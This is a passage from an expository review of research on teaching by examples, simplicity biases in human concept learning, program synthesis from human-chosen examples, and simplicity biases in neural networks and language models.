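People also seem to ask why a teacher chose particular examples. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model this with two linked equations, where *d* stands for the examples, *h* for a hypothesis and ∝ for "is proportional to":

P_teacher(*d* | *h*) ∝ P_learner(*h* | *d*)ᵅ

P_learner(*h* | *d*) ∝ P_teacher(*d* | *h*) P(*h*)

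The teacher favours examples that make the learner believe the right hypothesis, and the learner assumes such a teacher chose the examples. The number α controls how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit the hypothesis. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1. They solve the equations for the teacher and the learner by starting from random sampling and applying each equation in turn until the answers stop changing.

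For example, suppose a new word means either "dog" or "pet", with equal prior probability, and the teacher can show either a dog or a cat. If the teacher picks at random from the members of the concept, a learner who sees a dog uses the size principle to give "dog" a probability of 2/3. A teacher who means "pet" would do better to show the cat, and with α = 1 shows it three times out of four. A learner who expects this gives "dog" a probability of 4/5 on seeing a dog. Further rounds of this reasoning raise the probability to 6/7, then 8/9, approaching 1.

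In the first of three experiments, 73 students played a game about a hidden rectangle. Eighteen of them first acted as teachers and marked points inside or outside rectangles to help a learner. When they chose two points, corners accounted for 87% of the inside points after adjustment for area, and 97% of the outside points were in the band nearest the edge. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, but learners who had picked the points themselves did not. The two groups saw different points, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their beliefs about the teacher.

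The second experiment separated the two. Twenty-eight people looked at 27 lines, mostly of medium length, and chose three to teach someone else the range. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line, whereas randomly drawn lines would usually be medium. Another 84 people then saw three lines, chosen either by these teachers or at random, and judged whether further lines belonged to the same category. Half were told that a teacher had chosen the three lines and half that they were random, regardless of how they had really been chosen. Those told about a teacher generalized more narrowly. Strong sampling alone cannot explain this, because the lines came from the category in both cases.

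In the third experiment, 86 students taught or learned how three variables affect one another. Someone switches on the first variable twice, and all three come on each time. This could mean that the first variable causes both of the others, or that the variables form a chain, in which the first causes the second and the second causes the third. A teacher who meant the chain would probably have switched on the second variable as well. Learners who thought they had a teacher leaned towards the explanation that the first variable causes both of the others.

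Learners did not always reason this way. When the results included a surprising failure, only learners who had taught first showed the predicted effect. The pattern was similar for rectangles when one point was inside and one outside.

Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, combined this kind of reasoning with a preference for short descriptions. They asked 40 people to teach four rules about strings, such as "exactly five digits" or "begins and ends with a square bracket". The teachers gave between 1 and 13 examples per rule and mislabelled 6.6% of them. They often paired a string that fit the rule with one that almost did, such as 12345 and 1234A.

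Ouyang and Frank then gave these examples to two programs that had to choose between the right rule and two similar ones. Both programs had a prior that favoured short rules, but only one also modelled the teacher. That program did at least as well as the other across the settings they tried, and in one case its accuracy was 0.8, compared with 0.25 for the other program. For the bracket rule, both wrong alternatives are shorter than the right one, so if the examples fit all three, the program that doesn't model the teacher chooses a wrong rule because it prefers short ones. Choosing among three candidates is much easier than learning a rule from scratch, though.

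### Rules against secret codes

A teacher and a learner could also cheat by numbering the objects and the concepts and agreeing that each object stands for the concept with the same number. One example would then always be enough, but it would work as a code word, regardless of how the object related to the concept.

Sally Goldman and David Mathias proposed a condition in the 1990s to exclude such codes. If a set of examples teaches a concept, the same set with further correct examples of that concept must still teach it. The code fails this test because a second object would point to a different concept. A learner that takes the simplest fitting concept passes the test, since further correct examples can only rule out competing concepts. The Greedy method can fail it when a simple and a complicated rule both fit two sets of examples and each set teaches one of the rules. The condition would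 then require the combined sets to teach both rules, but the learner can choose only one.

Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Telle object in *Non-Cheating Teaching Revisited* that the condition also forbids honest changes of mind. A learner who sees the number 3 might guess "odd numbers", the simplest concept that fits. If the teacher adds 11, the learner might switch to "prime numbers", because two random odd numbers are less likely to both be prime than one is to be prime. Both examples are odd, so the condition forbids the switch, even though the teacher and learner are not using a secret code.

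They propose instead that the teacher and learner may share any beliefs they really hold about how likely each example is under each concept. The probability of a set of examples must follow from those beliefs by ordinary sampling. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, the teacher and learner may use that figure to identify the coin, but agreeing to pretend that the figure is different is cheating. This rule allows changes of mind but is hard to enforce, because an outsider may not be able to tell real beliefs from convenient ones. Some of their own proofs rely on probabilities chosen to make teaching easy.

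Even the stricter condition allows some cheating. A teacher and learner could agree on a language in which the concept being taught has the shortest description, and the teacher would then need no examples. Searcy and Shafto compare choosing the bias this way to telepathy. To rule it out, the teacher and learner must agree on the language before the teacher picks the concept, just as the Occam bound requires the learner to fix its weights before seeing the labels.

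## When teacher and learner disagree about what is simple

A teacher has to know how the learner ranks concepts to find the smallest set of examples that will teach one, but in practice teachers seldom know this. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes software that learns to edit text. A user shows that "Richard Feynman" should become "Mr Feynman". The software ranks rules that reuse the input above rules that insert fixed text, so it takes the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard" and then turns "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

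### People teaching program-writing systems

In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's examples are good enough for such systems. They asked 39 people, 25 of whom had studied computer science, to teach a computer six operations on lists of numbers. Participants read a one-sentence description of each operation and wrote up to ten examples, using as few as they thought necessary. They never saw what a system had learned.

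The researchers gave each person's examples to five systems that write programs from examples. Three search for logical rules, one imitates human learning, and one is a language model trained on code. The researchers tested the programs on 2,000 new cases, where guessing would score 50%, and counted only the best of the five scores.

| Operation | Accuracy, no computer science background | Accuracy, computer science background |
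|---|---|---|
| Return the last element | 89% | 93% |
| Count the elements | 100% | 94% |
| Add a number at the end | 95% | 95% |
| Return the largest element | 96% | 79% |
| Drop the first *k* elements | 92% | 66% |
| Check whether the list is in ascending order | 85% | 74% |

Most sets of examples led either to a perfect program or to one no better than guessing, so an average of 79% means that roughly four sets in ten failed. The differences between the two groups were not statistically significant.

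Some participants gave faulty examples, and eleven sets illustrated the wrong operation throughout, such as removing the number *k* from the list instead of dropping the first *k* elements. When the researchers removed all faulty examples, accuracy on dropping the first *k* elements rose to 99% for people without a computer science background, but only to 69% for people with one. The scores for finding the largest element and checking the order hardly changed, so mistakes do not explain most of the failures on those two operations.

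Examples from an expert, a program synthesis researcher who knew how the systems worked, reached 100% on all six operations. For the largest element, the expert gave only three examples, while participants gave six or seven on average. But the expert's lists had 0, 12 and 14 elements, while at least three quarters of the participants' lists had fewer than seven. The expert's results prove that good enough examples exist, but because they come from one person, they only suggest that knowing the learner makes the difference.

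### "Last element" or "fourth element"

One participant tried to teach a system "last element" with two lists of four numbers each. The system learned "fourth element" instead, which also fitted both examples and was shorter in the system's own language.

Suppose a language's only list operations are taking the first element and removing it. "Fourth element" needs four steps, removing the first element three times and then taking the one now in front. "Last element" needs a loop that removes elements until only one is left. The loop's code is the same length for every list, but the code for a fixed position grows by one step with each place further along, so beyond some position the loop is shorter. The expert taught "last element" with one list of six numbers, because "sixth element" was longer than "last element" in the system's language.

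The expert's example works only if the teacher knows roughly where the loop becomes shorter. A teacher who doesn't know this could use one list of three different numbers and another of five. No fixed position is last in both, so these examples rule out every fixed-position rule, such as "third element" or "fourth element", however the learner ranks them. They contain eight numbers in total, the same as the participant's two lists.

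Checking the order of a list caused similar trouble. One participant gave 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 as ordered lists, and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 as unordered ones. From these examples, a system learned to compare only the first two numbers. Another participant's ordered lists all started with 0 or 1, and the only unordered one started with 3, so a system learned to classify a list as ordered if its first number is less than 2.

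Hocquette and colleagues also generated random examples and concluded that the systems learned better from these than from people's, but the evidence is mixed. They compared people's examples with random ones six times, using two, three or ten examples from each group of participants. People's examples did significantly worse than at least one kind of random example in three of these comparisons, two of which used only two examples. A safer conclusion is that people's examples were no better than random ones.

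The participants also had to teach without feedback or advice on choosing examples. The language model had only 16 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have interpreted more of the lessons correctly.

### Minimal examples for a different learner

In *Think Big, Teach Small*, Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues (2021) tested the reverse situation, in which examples that are perfect for one learner go to others. They gave 30 people, two program-induction systems and several GPT models minimal witness sets for P3, the seven-instruction language used to study teaching size.

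Some of these sets show that the length of a concept's program in P3 can differ from how simple the concept seems to people. In P3, "print the first digit" takes one instruction, and the single example 0 → 0 teaches it. From that example, people might well infer "copy the input", which takes four instructions. Another set contains only 0 → 011. The intended rule is to print 011 if the input starts with 0, 1 if it starts with 1, and 00 if it is empty. This rule seems arbitrary, but its P3 program has only four instructions: print the first symbol, change it to the next symbol in P3's cycle, and print the result twice. If the input starts with 1, the next symbol is a dot, which counts as blank, so the output is just 1.

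The main test used eight such concepts. Learners predicted the outputs for new inputs after seeing the minimal set of one to three examples, and again after seeing more. The table gives averages over four levels of complexity.

| Learner | Correct after the minimal set | Correct after five more examples |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% |
| MagicHaskeller (program induction) | 0% | 25% |
| Louise (program induction, most frequent answer) | 26% | 51% |
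| Largest GPT-3 model | 31% | 58% |

Eight concepts are too few to rank the learners reliably. But a learner that shared P3's ranking would have scored 100% from the minimal sets, and none of these learners came close.

Jaimovitch-López and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on 300 concepts. The largest model averaged 18% after the minimal sets and 43% after five more examples. With the extra examples, it scored 75% on programs of one or two instructions but only 22% on programs of seven or eight. The 18% and 43% averages give equal weight to each level of complexity, although the simplest level has 5 concepts and the most complex has 150. Weighting every concept equally lowers them to about 11% and 29%. Larger models did not consistently score higher, and the smallest scored 26% after the minimal sets.

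In another test, on 125 concepts, the largest model scored 17% after minimal sets of examples and 15% after random sets of the same size. Adding the same five examples to both raised the scores to 40% and 45%. Choosing examples to suit P3 therefore gave GPT-3 little or no advantage.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable. In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested later methods on 100 list operations, with up to ten examples of each. In one method, a language model proposed 64 rules in words, condensed them to eight and turned these into programs. This method learned about as many operations as people did, and more than GPT-4o did when it wrote programs directly. The main difficulty was generating the right rule, which was among the 64 proposals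 in only 46% of trials.

Parab and colleagues did not use examples designed for another learner, so their results do not measure how much a mismatch impairs learning. Greater ability does not necessarily remove the mismatch. In the number game, for instance, three leading models from 2026 settled on "odd numbers" where most people were more cautious.

### What the extra examples are for

A minimal set of examples rules out every concept that the teacher expects the learner to prefer to the target. If the learner ranks concepts differently, it may also prefer others to the target, and the teacher needs more examples to rule those out.

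The eight objects with features a, b and c show how this disagreement can increase the number of labels a teacher needs. A learner that counts these features learns "a is 0" from two labels, 000 as a member and 100 as a non-member. A learner whose basic features are b, c and x, where x means "a differs from b", will instead conclude from the same labels that the rule is "x is 0". For this second learner, "a is 0" is the two-feature rule "b matches x", so the teacher needs four labels. Adding 110 as a non-member and 010 as a member is enough.

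Description length also gives an estimate of how many more examples the learner needs. Each extra bit takes about one more random yes/no label to offset, so a target whose description is 10 bits longer in the learner's language than the teacher assumes needs about 10 more labels. An example with many possible outputs can rule out far more concepts than a yes/no label, and a well-chosen example can eliminate a whole family of rules, as the lists of three and five numbers do.

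### Choosing more varied examples

A teacher who doesn't know the learner's ranking can vary every feature that should not matter, such as the length of a list or the size of its numbers. The expert's success with long, varied lists supports this strategy, as do the failures caused by lists that were too similar. But Hocquette and colleagues did not test whether advising people to vary their examples would help. Asking only for more examples may not be enough, since participants already gave more than the expert did.

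### Feedback and questions

A teacher who can see the learner's answers can correct its mistakes without knowing its language. The person who taught "last element" would probably have noticed the problem after seeing the system's answer for a list of five.

Pu and colleagues asked 48 people to communicate patterns on a 7 × 7 grid to two simulated robots by placing one symbol at a time. After each symbol, the robot displayed the pattern it had inferred. One robot accepted any pattern that fitted the symbols, while the other favored patterns that a helpful person would use those symbols to communicate. People needed fewer symbols with practice. They needed 2.8 fewer on average with the second robot, and 77% found it easier to work with. They could show the second robot the corners of a pattern, but often had to mark empty cells for the first to show where the pattern ended.

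Both robots gave feedback, so the difference between them shows the value of reasoning about the teacher. As for the value of feedback itself, *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence for Source Code* (2022) cites work in which human feedback during a dialogue cut language models' error rate in writing programs by up to half.

A learner can also ask questions. If it is considering both "fourth element" and "last element", it can find out which is right by asking about one list of five different numbers. But it has to think of both rules and ask about a case where they differ. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tests this skill in language models by letting them choose their own test cases for a hidden rule. In one game, the rule is "body part", but the initial examples are all sense organs. The model tests more sensory structures because they resemble those examples. Since sense organs are also body parts,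 both rules predict the same answers, and the model cannot learn which one is right.

### Explaining the rule in words

A teacher who can state the rule may not need examples. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested language models on altered rules of arithmetic. Most models did better when given only the rule than when given only 512 examples. GPT-5 was an exception, with 87.7% accuracy from the examples and 83.7% from the rule.

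Words work less well when the teacher and learner perceive different features. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) studied this in *Show or Tell?* with a game in which learners collected objects whose colour and shape determined their value. Teachers either sent chat messages or demonstrated by playing the round themselves. Some teachers could see the colours and shapes that the learner saw, while others saw only each object's value.

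| Teaching method | Average score, teacher saw colours and shapes | Average score, teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so chat did not measurably help when the teacher could not see the colours and shapes. When the teacher saw the same features as the learner, however, chat could convey a more complex rule. In one version, the most valuable objects were pink circles, and only learners with this kind of teacher and chat gave the combination its proper weight. Learners who watched demonstrations were more likely to favour circles of any colour, which is a simpler rule.

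People can also misunderstand short, clear descriptions. The participants who taught the wrong list operation had all read a one-sentence description of the right one.

### Estimating the learner's bias

A teacher can also use a learner's answers to work out what the learner tends to believe. Ross and Andreas (2024), in *Toward In-Context Teaching*, describe two students learning fractions. One says that 1/5 × 2/5 is 2/5, which suggests the student keeps a common denominator when multiplying, as one does when adding. The other multiplies correctly but adds numerators and denominators separately, applying the procedure for multiplication to addition. The first student needs examples of multiplication, and the second needs examples of addition.

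Ross and Andreas built a teaching program, ATOM, that finds the prior that best explains a student's answers so far and then picks the example that should help such a student most. With simulated students, ATOM did almost as well as a program that knew each student's prior from the start. GPT-4 did better than choosing examples at random but worse than ATOM.

They then taught people a numerical function after giving them a misleading hint about it. Examples chosen by ATOM or GPT-4 both scored about a third higher than random examples on a measure of how correct people's guesses were over time. In 71% of cases, ATOM identified which of two kinds of hint a person had received, while GPT-4 did so in 53%, close to chance. Since GPT-4 taught about as well, some of the benefit probably came from choosing generally helpful examples instead of estimating the person's prior. The improvement was significant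 for only one of the two kinds of hint.

Learners can also make mistakes when they check whether an example fits a concept. Telle and colleagues studied this in GPT-5-nano, a small model that had to say which of five prime numbers divides a given number. They first measured how often it made mistakes on each pairing of a prime with a number up to 1,000. When they used these measurements to choose which number to show, the model named the wrong prime at most 2% of the time, compared with more than half the time for some other numbers. With 20 trials for each pair, the measurements took 100,000 questions, so this approach makes sense only when a teacher can test the learner easily or reuse the results for many lessons.

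## Do people prefer simple concepts?

To predict what a person will infer, a teacher needs to know whether people prefer simple concepts. People may find simple concepts easier to learn, they may choose a simple concept over a complicated one that fits the examples equally well, and this choice may make them right more often. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. For instance, someone could struggle with long rules because they overload her memory, but have no tendency to guess short ones.

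### Six types of concept

In 1961, the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published a classic experiment on learning concepts with three yes/no features. Three such features give eight possible objects, and there are 70 ways to choose four of them as members of a concept. Many of these choices become identical if we swap features or swap which value of a feature counts as 1. Grouping those together leaves six types.

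| Type | Example: members | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | a is 0 |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | a matches b |
| III | 000, 001, 010, 101 | if c is 0, then a is 0; if c is 1, then b is 0 |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | at most one feature is 1 |
| V | 000, 001, 010, 111 | a is 0, but with 111 in place of 011 |
| VI | 000, 011, 101, 110 | an even number of features are 1 |

Participants classified the objects one at a time and were told the right answer after each guess. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996) recount in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli* that people learned Type I fastest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V at about the same speed, and Type VI slowest. A 1994 replication found the same order. The rule for Type VI is short in English, so the length of a concept's English description is a poor guide to how hard the concept is to learn.

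### Formula length and difficulty

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that a concept's difficulty depends on the number of literals in its shortest formula. He gave lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 for the six types, which match the order of difficulty exactly.

Feldman then tested 41 types of concept, covering every type with three or four features and two to four objects in the smaller category. The 215 participants studied drawings of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. They saw all the amoebas on a screen for 10 to 20 seconds, sorted into examples and non-examples, and then classified each one from memory.

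In Feldman's study, people learned concepts less accurately as the formulas for them got longer. They also did better when the smaller of the two categories was labelled as the examples. This may explain an old finding that people learn "a and b" more easily than "a or b". Both rules have two literals, but the first picks out one of the four combinations of a and b, while the second picks out three. Formula length and this labelling effect together explained about half the variance in accuracy. Feldman attributed the rest to unknown strategies.

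Feldman had shortened the formulas by approximate methods, and Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, found shorter ones for some of the six types. Type III needs only four literals: "(not a and not c) or (not b and c)". Type IV needs five: "(not a and (not b or not c)) or (not b and not c)". The lengths for Types I to VI are then 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10, which no longer match the order of difficulty. Type II is now as long as Type III, although people learn Type II faster. Type V is two literals longer than Type III, although people find them about equally hard.

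The problem extends beyond the six types. Other researchers revised the lengths of 148 of the 253 types in Feldman's catalogue. In their own experiments, participants often used rules longer than necessary, of the kind someone might reach by trying one feature at a time and then adding fixes for the exceptions. Length still roughly tracks difficulty, but people may never find the shortest formula.

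Feldman's participants also saw the label of every object, so they had no unlabeled objects to generalize to. His experiment measured how easily people learn and remember a concept. Testing which concept they would choose after seeing only some of the labels requires a different kind of experiment.

### A grammar that tolerates exceptions

*A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Noah Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2007) presents a Bayesian model of human learning called Rational Rules. Each hypothesis is a rule made of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative consists of feature values joined by "and". A grammar supplies the prior, which favours shorter rules. The model averages over all settings of the grammar's probabilities, which also favours rules that reuse the same features.

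With four features, the model's formula gives the rule "feature 1 is 0" a prior of 1 in 288 (the paper prints half that value). It gives the rule "features 1 and 3 are 0, or features 2 and 4 are 0" a prior of about 1 in 17 million.

The model also allows rules to have exceptions. Each label that a rule gets wrong multiplies the rule's likelihood by e⁻ᵇ, where *b* is an adjustable number. Suppose the learner sees nine labelled objects that Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer used in a 1978 experiment. The short rule gets seven of them right and the long rule gets all nine. The short rule starts with about 59,000 times the weight of the long rule. Its two exceptions divide that advantage by e²ᵇ, so it keeps the greater weight as long as *b* is below about 5.5.

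This tolerance helps explain why some of the six types are harder to learn than others. With *b* set to 3, the model predicts error rates of 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48%, which matches the order of difficulty for people. Types II and III both have four-literal rules, but for Type III, "a is 0" classifies six of the eight objects correctly, so the model often uses that simpler rule instead. For Type II, no single feature does better than chance, so the model is less likely to use a simpler rule in place of the right one.

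Goodman and colleagues also tested how people generalize from a few examples. They showed 47 students drawings with seven yes/no features, which allow 128 different objects. For each concept, students saw three to six members and two non-members for 15 to 30 seconds, and then classified all 128 objects without feedback. Most of those who answered consistently seemed to use rules with only one or two features.

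One student's answers agreed with the rule "feature 5 is 0" on 97% of the objects. That rule was wrong about one of the five examples the student had seen, while the equally short rule "feature 1 is 1" was right about all five. The student evidently cared more about having a simple rule than about finding the simple rule that best fit the examples.

The researchers used their own model, which favours short rules, to help infer each student's rule, so they may have overstated how often students used short rules. But a student who follows one feature on 97% of 128 objects is almost certainly using a very simple rule.

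### Which terms people think in

Whether a concept has a short rule depends on the vocabulary used to write the rule. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, used this to investigate which terms people have in their mental vocabulary. If people learn a concept quickly, it probably has a short rule in that vocabulary.

In one experiment, researchers taught 108 concepts to 1,596 people as meanings of an invented word, "wudsy". Participants saw 25 sets of one to five coloured shapes. For each set, they judged which shapes were wudsy before seeing the right answers. Earlier sets stayed on the screen, which reduced the demands on memory.

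The researchers fitted Bayesian learners with different vocabularies to some of the data and tested them on the rest. The table shows how much of the variation each learner explained for concepts that need only simple logic.

| Model | Variation in individual responses | Variation in average accuracy between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | 88% | 60% |
| "And", "or", "not" | 87% | 70% |
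| "Not both" as the only connective | 84% | 61% |
| The first vocabulary, with no preference for short rules | 77% | 6% |
| Similarity to remembered examples | 55% | 15% |

The main measure was the probability that each model gave to the unseen data. The five-term vocabulary scored highest, but a statistical test could not distinguish it from several others, including the one with "and", "or" and "not". The test did rule out "not both" as the only connective, although that term can express every concept in this group. The full analysis, which included concepts such as "another object has the same shape", also favoured terms for "all" and "some" that range over objects, but not those that range over sets or properties of objects.

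Removing the preference for short rules made the model's predictions much worse, and it then explained hardly any of the differences in accuracy between concepts. Since people were judging new objects, this suggests that they lean towards simple rules when they guess, as well as finding them easier to remember. However, the researchers chose the concepts by hand, and all the concepts have exact rules, so the results may not carry over to concepts such as "dog".

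### Rules for transforming lists

Rules can also describe procedures. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) studied how people learn 100 operations on lists of numbers. One operation repeats every element, so that 1, 3, 9, 7 becomes 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7. A stranger operation outputs the list's third, second and first elements, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh elements. In each of 11 trials per operation, participants saw a list, typed the output they expected, and then saw the correct output.

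The 389 people in the analysis typed the exact output 52% of the time on average. Accuracy on individual operations ranged from 4% to 87%. At least half the learners mastered each of 54 operations within eight trials, and about half never mastered the strange operation.

Rule and colleagues compared these people with six computer models. The most direct implementation of a preference for simplicity tries programs roughly in order of length and takes the first that fits. Even with more than a million steps per trial, it did no better than people at the 25th percentile. The number of programs grows exponentially with length, so it rarely reached the longer ones. Codex, an early language model for writing code, learned about as many operations as people at the 25th percentile.

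The researchers' own model, MPL, can build a program from the examples. One of its operations copies the examples into the program as a list of memorized cases. Another lines up those cases and replaces the parts that differ with variables. These two operations are enough to produce the strange rule. Although the resulting program is long, the series of steps that derives it is short. MPL penalizes the length of both the program and the series of steps, and it did much worse when the researchers removed either penalty.

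With 500,000 search steps per trial, MPL and an older model called Fleet both learned about as well as people. With 5,000 steps, Fleet did much worse, but MPL's performance dropped only a little. MPL stayed within the range of human performance even with 50 steps. The result with 50 steps matters because the median participant answered in about 15 seconds, enough time for only a few dozen steps if each takes half a second.

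These results favour MPL partly because the researchers chose mostly tasks that suit the kinds of reasoning built into it. MPL also failed completely on some operations that people usually get right, such as finding the largest number in a list, adding up a list and reversing it, so people must have other ways of deriving programs. Still, the comparison suggests that a rule may seem simple because it is easy to work out from the examples, even if its program is long.

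### Judging by similarity

A rival theory holds that people remember examples, or an average of the examples called a prototype, and put a new object into the category it most resembles, without needing rules. This fits the fact that people consider some members of a category more typical than others. In a 1994 repeat of Medin and Schaffer's experiment, participants put the object 0000, which they had never seen in training, into the first category 82% of the time. It differs from most of that category's examples in only one feature.

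A learner that is unsure which rule is right can produce the same effect. The leading hypotheses in Rational Rules all put 0000 in the first category, so the model does too, with a probability of 95%. Average judgements don't distinguish the theories either. Across all 16 objects, Rational Rules explained 98% of the variation in these judgements with one adjustable parameter, while a model that compares objects with stored examples explained 96% with at least four.

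The evidence against prototypes is stronger. If people compared objects with the averages of two categories, they should find it easiest to learn categories that a weighted sum of the features can separate. In 1981, Medin and Paula Schwanenflugel found that such categories could be harder to learn than closely matched ones that no weighted sum can separate.

The theory that people learn by storing examples is harder to rule out. In Type II, each object differs in a single feature from three others, two of which belong to the other category. A learner that relies on overall similarity should therefore find Type II harder than Types III, IV and V, but people find it easier. Supporters of the theory reply that people learn to ignore the irrelevant feature. Stored-example models that include this kind of attention predict the correct order of difficulty for all six types without using any rules.

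Nosofsky and Palmeri tested this explanation with features that are hard to attend to separately. They taught the six types to 288 students, using patches of colour that varied in hue, brightness and saturation. With these colours, Type II was significantly harder than Types III and IV. A model with stored examples and no learned attention explained 94% of the variation in errors.

Formula length alone cannot explain this reversal, because the formulas are the same whether the features are colours or shapes. A defender of rules could answer that people do not treat hue and saturation as basic features, so these formulas use the wrong terms. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers can find out beforehand which features people treat as basic.

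Individual people's answers give better support for rules. In the "wudsy" experiment, many participants made mistakes for a while and then suddenly answered almost everything correctly, as if they had found the rule. The 1994 study also recorded how each person classified seven new objects. Rational Rules explained 85% of the variation in how often each pattern of answers occurred. A model that treated the seven answers as independent explained only 24%, even when it used the correct average for each object. One person's answers thus tend to be consistent with a single rule.

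In *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, Donkin, Newell and colleagues warn that conclusions about people's strategies depend heavily on which models researchers compare and which data they collect. People may well use both rules and remembered examples, depending on the task.

### Choosing between a point and a line

A more direct way to test whether people prefer simpler explanations is to give them two that fit equally well. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, Piasini and colleagues (2025) showed 202 people two shapes and ten scattered dots. The dots were scattered around a point in one of the shapes, like seeds from a flower in one of two flower beds, and participants had to decide which shape contained that point.

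A line can produce dots in more places than a single point can, so the marginal likelihood penalizes the line and favours the point when the dots are equally far from both. Piasini and colleagues split this penalty into four parts and designed a pair of shapes to test each one. They then repeated the experiment with 201 other people, who had to say which shape was closer to the centre of the dots. The right answer here does not depend on simplicity.

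| Part of the penalty | What it penalizes | Sensitivity, "Which shape produced the dots?" | Sensitivity, "Which shape is closer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | A line compared with a point | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Boundary | A best-fitting position at the end of a shape | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Volume | A longer line | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Robustness | The way a shape bends near the dots | 2.21 | 2.27 |

Someone with a sensitivity of 0 considers only distance, while someone with a sensitivity of 1 balances distance and simplicity as Bayes' rule requires. The sensitivity of 4.66 means people gave the difference between a point and a line nearly five times as much weight, relative to distance, as they should have. They were close to the ideal for boundaries and gave too little weight to length. Piasini and colleagues suggest that people rely most on the differences that are easiest to see or calculate.

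The researchers also trained neural networks on both questions. The networks that learned to identify the source of the dots developed sensitivities close to 1, while those that learned to pick the closer shape had sensitivities close to 0. People, however, preferred simplicity to a similar degree on both questions. The comparison is uneven because the networks trained extensively on the right answers to each question, while people had a short practice session and then received feedback only after every 100 trials. Still, it suggests that instructions alone do not eliminate people's preference for simplicity.

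The study is a preprint that Piasini and colleagues have not yet revised in response to reviews. One reviewer found it very hard to understand, noted that it used only four pairs of shapes, and doubted that these sensitivities amount to a preference for simple shapes. Piasini and colleagues replied that the preference is visible without their model, because people tended to choose the simpler shape when the dots were equally far from both. Another reviewer doubted that people could calculate such penalties on the fly and suggested that they might use rough shortcuts.

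### When the preference helps

In the first of these tasks, even an ideal preference for simplicity would have added only about five correct answers over the whole experiment, compared with judging by distance alone. People whose sensitivities were further from 1 tended to be less accurate, especially for dimensionality, where the correlation was −0.69. Since the average participant greatly overweighted dimensionality, many would probably have done better with a weaker preference. When participants were asked which shape was closer, any preference for simplicity could only cause mistakes.

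Most experiments on rules cannot measure such a benefit. For example, Goodman and colleagues asked students to classify 128 objects from a few examples, but they had picked the examples at random without a rule in mind, so there was no right answer to find.

A preference for simplicity does less harm if more evidence can overturn it. In a 1993 experiment, participants learned to sort eight objects with four features into two categories. The rules "feature 1 is 1" and "feature 2 is 1" each gave the right category for six of the objects, while "features 3 and 4 match" was right for all eight. After one round of training, 73% of judgements put the new object 1110 into the first category, as the single-feature rules predict. By the end of training, only 36% did, so most participants had given up the simpler rules. The Rational Rules model makes the same switch, because each repetition of the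 examples makes it less plausible that the exceptions are mistakes.

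## Simplicity preferences in neural networks and language models

The designers of Rational Rules gave it a grammar that makes long rules improbable. Nobody writes such a prior into a neural network. A network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, and training changes them until the outputs match the labels of the examples. Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Neither the formula nor gradient descent includes a measure of description length, so a preference for simple concepts can only arise indirectly.

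### Drawing parameters at random

One possible source of a simplicity preference is how parameters map to concepts. For example, a network with a single unit and two yes/no features, a and b, might output "member" if *t* + *u*a + *v*b is positive, where *t*, *u* and *v* are its parameters. If we draw the parameters independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the 16 possible concepts have very unequal chances of being produced.

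| Concepts | Number | Share if all 16 were equally likely | Share with random parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is a member, or nothing is | 2 | 12.5% | 55% |
| One feature, such as "a is 1" | 4 | 25% | 19% |
| "And" and "or" rules, such as "a and b" | 8 | 50% | 25% |
| "a matches b" and "a differs from b" | 2 | 12.5% | 0% |

The simplest concepts are common because many settings produce them. For example, whenever *t* is positive and too large for *u* and *v* to cancel, every object is a member. A single unit cannot express the matching rule, but networks with more layers can.

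Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied this effect in a larger network. The parameter-function map links each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes with that setting. Their network took seven yes/no features as input and had two layers of 40 units each. Seven features allow 128 objects and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) concepts. They drew the parameters at random up to 10 billion times and recorded the resulting concept each time.

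The *r*th most common concept had a probability of about 1/(89*r*), so the most common one appeared about once in 89 draws. All the common concepts were simple. Since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity using a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which counts the distinct patterns in the string of 128 labels. Using the length of the shortest logical formula instead gave similar results. If the 1/(89*r*) pattern holds for even the rarest concepts, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but 10 billion draws can directly confirm the pattern over only about ten of those orders.

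The result resembles Solomonoff's prior, with random parameters in place of a random program. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain it with a general bound for maps that are themselves simple to describe:

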